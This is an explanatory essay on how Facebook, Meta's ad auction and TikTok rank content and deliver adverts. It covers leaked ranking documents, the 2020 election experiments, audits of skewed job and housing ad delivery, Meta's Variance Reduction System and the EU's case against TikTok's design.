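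Bad posts were hard to demote if their ranking scores were very high. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook's usual penalty could halve a score, which would make no visible difference to such a post. Live video had a separate boost that could multiply a post's score by up to 600. Facebook capped this multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

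### Posts that are "bad for the world"

The demotion tests described earlier began with a survey that asked Facebook users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. These stated preferences include a judgement that comments and clicks can't capture, since a user might enjoy a post and still think everyone would be better off without it. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people.

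In its summary, the team called the results of the first, stronger demotion good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". Facebook approved a version that applied a weaker demotion to more posts. This version left more of the objectionable material in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits or time spent.

The fall in visits is hard to interpret. People may have missed posts they privately enjoyed, or they may have had fewer arguments to come back to. Either way, a company that lets a drop in visits block a change will tend to adopt the improvements that don't reduce visits, such as removing points for anger. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That could be true even if the effect on visits often decided whether a change was made.

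### Meta's reply

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had passed the documents to American regulators and to Congress. Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in October 2021, said reporters were using them unfairly. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, rejected the charge that the company ignored inconvenient research. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accuses the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" and argues that a company may have good reasons to turn down a researcher's idea. Vanian (2021), in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*, reports that Zuckerberg called the coverage a coordinated effort to paint a false picture.

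The complaint about selection is partly fair. The documents are fragments, often written by people whose job was to find problems, and a memo by one researcher isn't company policy. Some of the released papers are also more favourable to Facebook than the headlines were. But Meta holds the complete record, and Clegg doesn't dispute the weights or the results of particular tests in his reply.

Zuckerberg also argued that a company chasing profit wouldn't have made the 2018 change, because Facebook knew people would spend less time on the site (ABC News, 2021). The best-known figure for this reduction, roughly 50 million hours a day, comes from Facebook's (2018) results for 2017. It describes a drop in late 2017, when Facebook cut back on viral videos, before it announced the new feed. With 1.4 billion daily users, the drop was about two minutes each, or around 5% of the total according to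 the BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online*.

Accounts differ on how the change later affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Facebook had predicted. Metz cites a finding in an internal note from November 2019 that, during 2018, the metric had increased the time people spent looking at their feeds, as well as revenue and daily users. These accounts could both be right if people watched less video elsewhere in the app while reading more of the feed, but this is a guess. Even if time spent fell, accepting that to keep people commenting and coming back would make commercial sense for a company worried about losing them.

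### Turning the ranking off in 2020

The leaked tests mostly measured what people did on Facebook. For the 2020 presidential election, outside academics and Meta researchers worked together on experiments that also measured what people thought. The academics proposed the questions and had the final say over the writing, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It also paid the research costs, according to a later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Michael Wagner, an academic who monitored the collaboration, thought the studies were rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

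*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the studies' methods and results. The researchers recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020. For one of the Facebook experiments, 14.6 million people saw the invitation and 193,880 agreed to take part, a rate of 1.3%. These volunteers were heavy users, and those whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted the results to make them more representative, but as with YouTube's surveys, weighting can't correct for every difference between volunteers and other users.

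In the main experiment, some participants on Facebook and Instagram kept their ranked feeds and others got a chronological feed, from 24 September to 23 December. As mentioned earlier, the chronological group spent a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. They also liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. Facebook's staff could have predicted the drop in use. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe an internal presentation from 2018 in which an employee wrote that use falls immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off.

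On Facebook, the share of posts people saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw, and posts from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. People saw more political content overall, and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Someone who mainly wants less abuse would therefore prefer a different feed from someone who mainly wants fewer false stories.

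After three months, the researchers found no significant difference in how far apart people were on political issues, how much they disliked the other party, how much they knew about the election or whether they voted.

Two other experiments on Facebook also found no detectable effect on polarisation. One removed all reshared posts, which reduced political news in the feed and cut time spent by about 5%. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

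### How much the null result proves

The experiments are good evidence that changing one American's feed for three months during an election doesn't noticeably change that person's politics. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, goes further in the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, saying that people may overstate social media's role in increasing polarisation. He adds that the results don't rule out such an effect in the past.

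Several things could explain the null result. Political news is a small fraction of what most people see on Facebook, and people also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites. Many had probably made up their minds long before the presidential election. Seeing less abuse may also have made people milder while seeing more untrustworthy news made them angrier, so that the two effects cancelled out. Finally, people had used ranked feeds for years, and switching the ranking off may not undo its earlier effects. A later experiment on X supports this last explanation.

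The experiments also couldn't test the Polish and Spanish parties' complaint, which was about what people write. Even in the chronological group, participants read posts by people who were trying to succeed on a ranked Facebook. If ranking had made a party's posts nastier, the chronological group saw those nastier posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter (now X), points out this limit. Testing the effect would mean changing the feed for a whole country or community and comparing what people there post with what people post elsewhere.

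*We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a letter published in *Science* in September 2024, in which five social scientists objected that the study of chronological feeds hadn't accounted for temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its ranking around the election. Roose and colleagues had reported one of these changes in 2020. Several days after the vote, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets such as CNN more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Facebook said it had always meant the changes to be temporary.

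So for part of the experiment, the comparison group had a more cautious feed than Facebook normally provides. This criticism most affects the finding that a chronological feed has much more untrustworthy content, because the gap might be smaller, or even reversed, under ordinary ranking. It affects the finding about attitudes less. A calmer ranked feed could have hidden an effect by narrowing the difference between the two groups, but the emergency changes alone are no reason to think there was one.

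### The feed since then

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects like politics, the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. The company's researchers had been asking for a similar change since 2019.

Reducing political content did not restore Facebook's growth. Social Media Today, summarising further documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal, reports that engagement did not rise and that Meta gradually put some of the political content back. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news publishers lost visibility. It compares reactions to news posts before and after major changes to the algorithm, with pages run by restaurant chains,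 shops, sports leagues and streaming services as a comparison group. Reactions are an indirect measure of visibility, since people can see news without reacting to it.

In November 2025, a federal judge ruling for Meta in an antitrust case found that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing posts from friends. Meta had an interest in a low figure because it was arguing that it competes with video apps such as TikTok, but the figure seems at odds with Facebook's 2018 promise to prioritise posts from friends and family.

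Meta still says its ranking predicts conversation, among other things. According to its public guide, the system estimates how likely a person is to comment on a post, how likely that person's friends are to comment if the person shares it, and whether the post will start a discussion. The system also uses surveys that ask whether a post was "worth your time" to predict what else people will find worthwhile.

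## Meta's advertising system: predicted interest and who sees which advert

Meta earns around 98% of its revenue from adverts, according to Neowin's *Meta will soon start using your chats with its AI*. The company earns more when people scroll for longer and when it better predicts which adverts they will respond to. The system that makes this prediction is separate from the one that ranks posts, and it affects who sees adverts for shoes, flats or jobs.

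### The auction

An advertiser gives Meta an advert, a description of the people who may see it, a budget and an objective, such as clicks or purchases. Whenever there is room for an advert in someone's feed, Meta runs an automatic auction among those that could fill it. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the published rule:

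*total value* = *advertiser's bid* × *estimated action rate* + *ad quality score*

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given user will do what the advertiser wants. Multiplying it by the bid for a click gives the expected value of showing the advert once. The quality score is Meta's rating of the advert's text and pictures. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's software controls the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality score, and the advertiser sees none of them.

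Suppose a garage and a nursery are both hiring, and each bids $2 for a click from either Joan or Ravi. Each advert has a quality score of $0.01. The action rates are invented.

| User and advert | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, garage job | 1.0% | $0.02 | $0.03 |
| Joan, nursery job | 1.5% | $0.03 | $0.04 |
| Ravi, garage job | 2.0% | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| Ravi, nursery job | 0.5% | $0.01 | $0.02 |

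Joan sees the nursery job and Ravi sees the garage job, although both employers wanted to reach both of them. The garage would have to bid more than $3 a click for Joan to see its advert. A much smaller gap in the predictions would produce the same result, because the winner gets the whole space. Real auctions are less absolute, since Meta spreads budgets over time and avoids repeatedly showing a person adverts from the same advertiser. But as with posts, the system gets no evidence of Joan's interest in an advert she never sees.

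### Inferring traits from likes

Meta can predict Joan's response without asking her age, politics or religion, but her behaviour may reveal them anyway. The best-known demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It reduced a table of the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers to 100 dimensions, then used these to predict what the volunteers had disclosed in profiles and questionnaires.

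| Distinction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black or white | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Smoker or non-smoker | 73% |
| Parents stayed together until the user was 21, or not | 60% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Few of the likes were obviously connected to the traits they predicted. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked a page that was explicitly about being gay, and one of the best predictors of a high intelligence score was liking curly fries.

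An accuracy of 88% means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model would tell them apart 88% of the time. It would do much worse at finding gay men in a crowd. If 50 men out of 1,000 were gay, a cut-off low enough to identify 40 of them would also flag roughly 200 straight men (assuming the model's scores follow bell curves). An advertiser can tolerate these errors because a wasted advert costs very little. But the same list would endanger everyone on it if a government that punishes homosexuality had it.

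Later work extended the method to personality. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) found that predictions from likes correlated at 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for judgements by people who knew them. The volunteers in these studies chose to use a personality-test app, so they may not be typical. However, platforms now have far richer records than likes.

Facebook lets users remove some of the interests it has inferred about them. But Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, point out that users can't correct an inference that they would not be interested in something, such as working at a lumber yard.

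### Neutral targeting and skewed audiences

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook would show job and housing adverts to skewed audiences even when the advertiser had not asked it to. They spent over $8,500 on adverts that led to real websites. For the job adverts, they chose eleven occupations, made five adverts for each with different pictures, and ran them all at the same time for 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience. Facebook reports the gender of an advert's audience but not its race. The researchers therefore built the audience from North Carolina's voter records, taking white voters from some areas and a similar number of Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race.

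In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Among housing adverts, the audience was about 51% Black for cheap homes for sale and 73% Black for luxury rentals. A plain advert linking to Google also reached a mostly Black audience, so the evidence of skew comes from differences between adverts that ran side by side rather than from the makeup of any one audience.

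Competition from other advertisers can't explain those differences, because all the adverts in a test faced the same competition. To find the cause, the researchers took an advert for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics and removed parts of each. With blank pictures, the bodybuilding advert's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics advert's was 40% male. With the original pictures, the figures were over 75% and under 10%. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the gender split reversed within an hour, with no noticeable change in how often men and women clicked.

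The researchers then made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still showed the stereotypically masculine pictures to an audience that was 58% male and the stereotypically feminine ones to an audience that was 44% male. Software was evidently analysing the pictures and predicting who would respond before anyone had responded.

Ali and colleagues couldn't see what that software had learned from, but it was probably past responses to similar adverts. If more men than women have clicked on pictures of forests and chainsaws, showing a lumber job advert to men gets more clicks for the same money, so the auction favours showing it to them. This can happen without anyone at Facebook having a view on who should do lumber work. The objective puts cheap responses ahead of an equal chance to hear about the job, and that priority is a value embedded in the system.

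An advertiser's budget separately affects who sees an advert. When the team ran identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% male at the lowest budget to under 45% at the highest. Women appear to cost more to reach, so an employer with little money reaches a smaller share of women.

Facebook could reply that lumber adverts went to men because more men have the relevant experience, and American law lets employers take qualifications into account. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this explanation by pairing adverts for jobs that need similar qualifications but are at employers, or in industries, with different shares of women. They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, to audiences with roughly equal numbers of men and women.

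| Pair of jobs | Women already in such jobs | Facebook runs with a significant skew | LinkedIn runs with a significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at Domino's or Instacart | 2% or over 50% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer at Nvidia or Netflix | 19% (all staff) or 35% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales assistant at a car dealer or a jeweller | 18% or 62% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the advert for the employer with more women reached relatively more women. The one significant LinkedIn result only just passed the threshold, and nine tests would produce at least one such result by chance more than a third of the time. The evidence that LinkedIn's delivery wasn't skewed by gender is weaker than the evidence that Facebook's was, because the LinkedIn samples were smaller and the researchers couldn't infer gender for 31% to 43% of impressions in the runs they checked.

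The researchers had asked Facebook to show these adverts to people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each pair still showed a significant skew. An employer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a different objective, but not remove it. If women really are more likely to click on an Instacart advert, the predictions may have been right and the skew profitable, but that would not mean the skew reflected qualifications.

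### The 2022 settlement

Facebook had already agreed in 2019 to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. The agreement didn't address delivery, and Ali and colleagues warned that it could make delivery matter more, because advertisers with fewer targeting options leave Facebook more choice over who sees their adverts.

In June 2022, the American government sued Meta over housing adverts and settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. Meta's revenue that year was about $117 billion, or roughly the amount of the penalty every half a minute. More importantly, Meta had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it.

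For each group, the system calculates an eligible share and a delivered share. The eligible share is the group's share of all the adverts that people in the target audience saw over the previous 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of the showings of this particular advert. Then

*variance* = ½ × the sum of |*eligible share* − *delivered share*| over all groups

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but the advert goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the eligible shares, a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men. The system tries to move them by multiplying the bid for particular people. In the earlier example, multiplying the garage's bid for Joan by slightly more than 1.5 would put its advert in her feed.

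Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The part of the system that adjusts bids gets only a list of numbers summarising the user, not their gender or estimated race. The study of likes suggests that such a summary could still reflect both.

Among housing adverts shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% by gender for 91.7% of adverts and by estimated race for 81%. It also chose to use the system for job and credit adverts, without those targets.

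Imana and Shen's team tested the remedy by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, labelling one advert in each pair as housing to turn the system on. The adverts were for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta can reject housing adverts that lack the label. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Some of this success comes from the test's design, because the researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the adverts that the system had adjusted. Still, the system clearly moved different adverts towards a similar racial mix.

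The adjusted adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair advert, both of the groups compared saw it less. Splitting a $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men nearly always reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. Fairer delivery therefore doesn't have to mean that fewer people hear about an opportunity.

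The settlement also counts showings instead of people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. Because small and large adverts count equally, Meta could meet the racial target while exempting the largest 19% of adverts. Imana and colleagues estimate, using data on political adverts, that these could account for 79% of all showings, though they have no evidence that Meta exempts them. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and regulators, adds that the system does not account for disability, national origin or combinations of traits, such as being a Black woman.

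The system looks less effective for job and credit adverts, to which Meta extended it voluntarily, than for housing. Without the system, the hair advert's audience was 60–65% Black. Labelling it as a housing advert reduced this to 43–44%, but labelling it as a job or credit advert only reduced it to 55–60%. This result comes from one advert and three audiences, so it suggests a problem but does not reliably measure its size.

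In January 2023, the Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, a date that has now passed. Unless the court extended its oversight, Meta no longer has to meet the numerical targets, though it must still comply with the Fair Housing Act. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that in September Meta's help page still treated housing, employment and financial products as special categories. This suggests that Meta still uses the labels, but doesn't show whether or how they affect the auction.

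### Rulings in Europe

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing job adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the Defender found indirect discrimination based on sex, meaning that the system disadvantaged one sex without having an explicit rule about men and women. The Defender recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make job adverts non-discriminatory, but Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November. The Defender can't fine companies, so it would be up to the courts or other regulators to force a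 change.

### Conversations as a signal

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant in most regions to choose which posts and adverts to show them. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or adverts for boots. The company says more than a billion people used the assistant each month. Users can adjust their advert settings, but Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, reports that they can't opt out of this use of their conversations.

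A conversation can be a much clearer signal of interest than a pause over a photograph. If Joan asks the assistant how to choose a touring bicycle, she has stated a preference in her own words. But she stated it to get advice, and she may have been asking for her brother. She may also tell the assistant things she would never reveal through likes, such as that she is short of money, which makes her a good prospect for lenders.

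Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people adverts. That protects Joan from the most direct use of what she says, but a model could still infer the same traits from harmless subjects, as happened with the likes for curly fries.

### Does prediction steer people?

Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business, argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies like Meta treat records of behaviour as raw material for predictions, which they sell to other businesses. She argues that competition pushes these companies to make their predictions more certain, and that the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it. *'Hypernudge'* (2017), by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, describes how this influence might work. A nudge changes how someone encounters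 a choice without removing any options, as when a canteen puts the salad at eye level. Yeung's "hypernudge" does this for each person separately and keeps adjusting to how that person, and everyone else, responds.

Meta's auction fits the first half of Zuboff's account well, since advertisers bid for predicted actions, but it fits the second half less well. The estimated action rate is the chance that Joan will act if she sees the advert, not how much the advert changes that chance. If she has already decided to buy hiking boots, an advert for them scores highly even though it has little effect on what she does. Meta can therefore make money by finding people who were going to buy anyway.

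Experiments show that Facebook adverts change behaviour, usually by a small amount. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 randomised tests. In the median test, adverts raised purchases and similar outcomes by 5%, for example from 100 buyers to 105. When the researchers tried to estimate the effects without the random groups, their estimates were often badly wrong, even with detailed data on each user.

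Better prediction makes adverts more effective. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when Meta can't use data from other websites and apps to choose an audience. They estimated that the median advertiser's cost of gaining one extra customer would rise from about $44 to $60. This supports Zuboff's claim that the data are valuable for influencing people, but the influence is far from irresistible, since each extra customer costs about $44 even with the data.

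The evidence for adverts matched to personality is more disputed. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used likes to target extroverts and introverts with different adverts for a beauty shop, and found about 50% more purchases when the advert matched the person. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook's system chose who saw each advert within those groups, so people who saw matching adverts may have differed from those who saw mismatched ones in more than the wording they were shown. This is a serious problem because, in Ali and colleagues' study, the system sent adverts to different audiences based on transparent pictures that people could not see.

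People worry most about steering in politics. Before the 2020 election, researchers removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. However, most of the presidential adverts had gone to the parties' own supporters, and minds are especially hard to change in a presidential race. Zuboff prefers the example of a 2010 experiment in which Facebook showed some 61 million people a reminder to vote on American election day. The researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 people. That many votes could decide a close election, but the effect on any one person was tiny, and the reminder relied on the faces of friends who had voted rather than on a prediction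 about each user.

This evidence supports a weaker claim than Zuboff's. Meta can shift the average behaviour of large groups slightly, and its data help it do so more cheaply, but it can't reliably direct what a particular person does. Yeung's account fits the job adverts better because it concerns the choices people encounter, and Joan can miss the garage's advert without anyone persuading her of anything. The fit is imperfect, though, because somebody normally chooses the direction of a nudge, and neither the garage nor Meta seems to have wanted to keep women away. Yeung also doubts that telling people about such systems and asking for their consent can protect them. For example, Meta emailed users before it started using their conversations, but it could not have told Joan in any email which jobs she would stop seeing.

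## TikTok: inferring interest from watching, and the European Union's objection

TikTok opens on the "For You" feed, an endless series of short videos, and its recommender system infers what a person likes largely from how long they watch each one. A new user doesn't have to choose anything, whereas Netflix, YouTube and Facebook learn partly from choices such as which title to play or which friend to add. In November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces EU law on large platforms, objected to inferring what people like from how long they watch, because people also watch things that make them feel worse.

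### A measurement every few seconds

If Joan pauses on Facebook, she could be looking at any of the posts on her screen. On TikTok, one video fills the screen and plays automatically until she swipes it away, so the system can record how many seconds she watched each one. Even a quick skip is informative. Narayanan's assumptions about video length and skipping imply about 360 of these measurements an hour, whereas an hour of Netflix might produce one.

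TikTok has been fairly open about inferring interest from watching. In its 2020 account of the feed, summarised by Tech Brew (2020), it listed watching a video to the end, sharing it and following its creator as strong signals, and a user's device and language as weak ones. It also said it tries out each new video on a small group and shows it to more people if they respond well. This makes it easier for someone with no followers to reach a large audience than on a feed that mainly shows followed accounts.

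The computer scientist Julian McAuley, quoted in FlowingData (2021), thought TikTok's methods were fairly traditional. He attributed its advantage to huge amounts of data and users who are happy to let an algorithm choose for them, not to "some algorithmic magic".

### The leaked formula

McAuley was commenting on an internal TikTok document that The New York Times had obtained in 2021. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. Gizmodo reprinted its formula for scoring a video:

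*score* = *P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play)

This is a weighted sum in which *P* appears to be the predicted chance of a behaviour, *E* the expected watching time and *V* the weight. The document calls the equation "highly simplified".

Suppose Joan has had a lonely week, and the system is choosing between a funny cycling clip and a video of a stranger talking about loneliness. She is more likely to like the cycling clip, but would watch the video about loneliness for longer. In this invented example, a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 and a play 1.

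| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected seconds | Chance of a play | Score at 0.1 points a second | Score at 0.03 points a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling clip | 0.10 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.9 | 3.30 | 2.46 |
| Loneliness video | 0.02 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.9 | 4.30 | 2.20 |

The loneliness video ranks first if a second of watching is worth more than about 0.044 points.

*Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021), a copy of a report by The Verge, lists the four goals in the document: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The company's overall aim was to add daily active users, mainly by retaining users and increasing the time they spent in the app.

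The document also gives a commercial reason for variety. A user who keeps getting the same kind of video "would quickly get bored and close the app", so the system sometimes forces in something different. That helps people who get bored, but it may do less for someone who keeps watching videos about loneliness because they feel lonely.

### Learning within minutes

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by engineers at TikTok's creator, the Chinese company ByteDance, is the best public guide to how quickly such a system learns. The paper says the system runs in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses, but never mentions TikTok, so it is good evidence of what ByteDance can do but only indirect evidence about the For You feed.

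Monolith keeps training while people use it, whereas many recommender systems train on a stored batch of data and then stay fixed until the next round of training. When Joan finishes a video, the system logs the action and matches it with the facts it had about her and the video when it made the recommendation. This creates a new training example, which the system uses to adjust the vectors for Joan and the video. Every few minutes, it copies the changed vectors to the computers that make recommendations.

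The whole model takes up several terabytes, so copying it that often would be impractical. But only a small share of the user and video vectors change in any minute. If 100,000 vectors change, and each has 1,024 numbers, the system has to send about 400 megabytes. The network that turns vectors into predictions changes more slowly, so the engineers update it once a day.

They tested the benefit of more frequent updates on a public set of advert clicks, measuring the chance that a model scores a clicked advert above an unclicked one. This was about 79.4% for a model that didn't update, 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour. These gains were tiny, but in a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The paper doesn't explain why the live gain was so much larger.

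Liu and colleagues justify the speed by saying that a user interested in one topic "could shift their zeal every next minute". On this view, a preference is whatever holds a person's attention now. A system that learns this quickly can respond to Joan's bad mood before it passes.

### How fast the feed narrows

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, tested the feed with automated accounts set up to act interested in gaming, food or both. When a video matched an account's assigned interest, the account rewatched it, liked it and followed its creator. The feed began showing noticeably more matching videos after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Over the whole experiment, 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to the food accounts were about food.

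Although the accounts with both interests treated them equally, the researchers estimate that the feed settled at about 49% gaming and 18% food. A person whose feed is mostly about one subject may therefore have other interests that the system has detected but serves less.

Watching alone is enough to change the feed. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied the mobile app, which most people use, whereas earlier audits had mostly used the website. Each test account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and sports betting and fitness 1.5% each.

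Audits differ on which signal matters most. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, found that following a creator had the most influence, then watching for longer, then liking. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that many of their results no longer held. In its tests, watching was a stronger signal than following, and watching a video twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once. TikTok may have changed its system between the audits.

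Real people's feeds are less repetitive than those of automated accounts that follow a single interest. European data protection law lets people request their own records from a company, and 347 TikTok users gave theirs to researchers. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in 220 of these users' viewing histories. It counted a video as personalised if it was connected to the user's past behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a recent video the user had liked or watched to the end.

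A little over half of the videos met this definition. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still met it by chance. For automated accounts that behaved at random, the figure was 31%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok was using people's known interests for 30% to 50% of its recommendations. The true share could be higher, because a system that compares vectors can match a video to a person without any shared hashtag.

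They also found that users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for users with the least personalised feeds. The two groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, at 93% and 84%. The researchers take this as evidence that liking and following matter most, but the comparison is partly circular. A video could count as personalised because of a user's likes and follows, so people who liked and followed often had more chances for their videos to count.

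### Getting rid of a topic

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether users can undo the feed's inferences. They copied the viewing histories of their trained accounts into new accounts, then had accounts with the same history behave differently. In a first test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them, and under 5% for those that pressed "Not Interested" after each one. The last figure was no higher than for an account with no history.

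In 15 further runs across the three topics, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 and showed no clear difference in the other 5. The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of the 15 after "Not Interested".

Whether such a return is a fault depends on what the person wants. Someone who has changed their mind about cookery would be pleased to see it again. Someone trying to stop gambling might watch one betting video in a weak moment and then find the feed full of them. The system records the same behaviour in both cases. The button is also hard to find, since users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to reach it.

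Like other automated accounts, these behaved far more consistently than people do. They also had no other interest to replace the unwanted one, so a real user who starts watching something else might find it easier to change their recommendations.

### The Commission's case

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Otherwise, it mostly lets them decide how to rank posts but makes them responsible for the risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the two main duties. Article 34 requires a platform to diligently assess the risks from its service, including how the design of its recommender system influences them. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

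The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. It published its first preliminary finding on the app's design on 6 February 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It objected to endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, notifications and the highly personalised feed, saying that constant new content can put people into "autopilot mode". It also said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. It suggested disabling endless scrolling over time, adding effective screen breaks and adapting the recommender system. In July it made a separate preliminary finding about the safety of children's accounts, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

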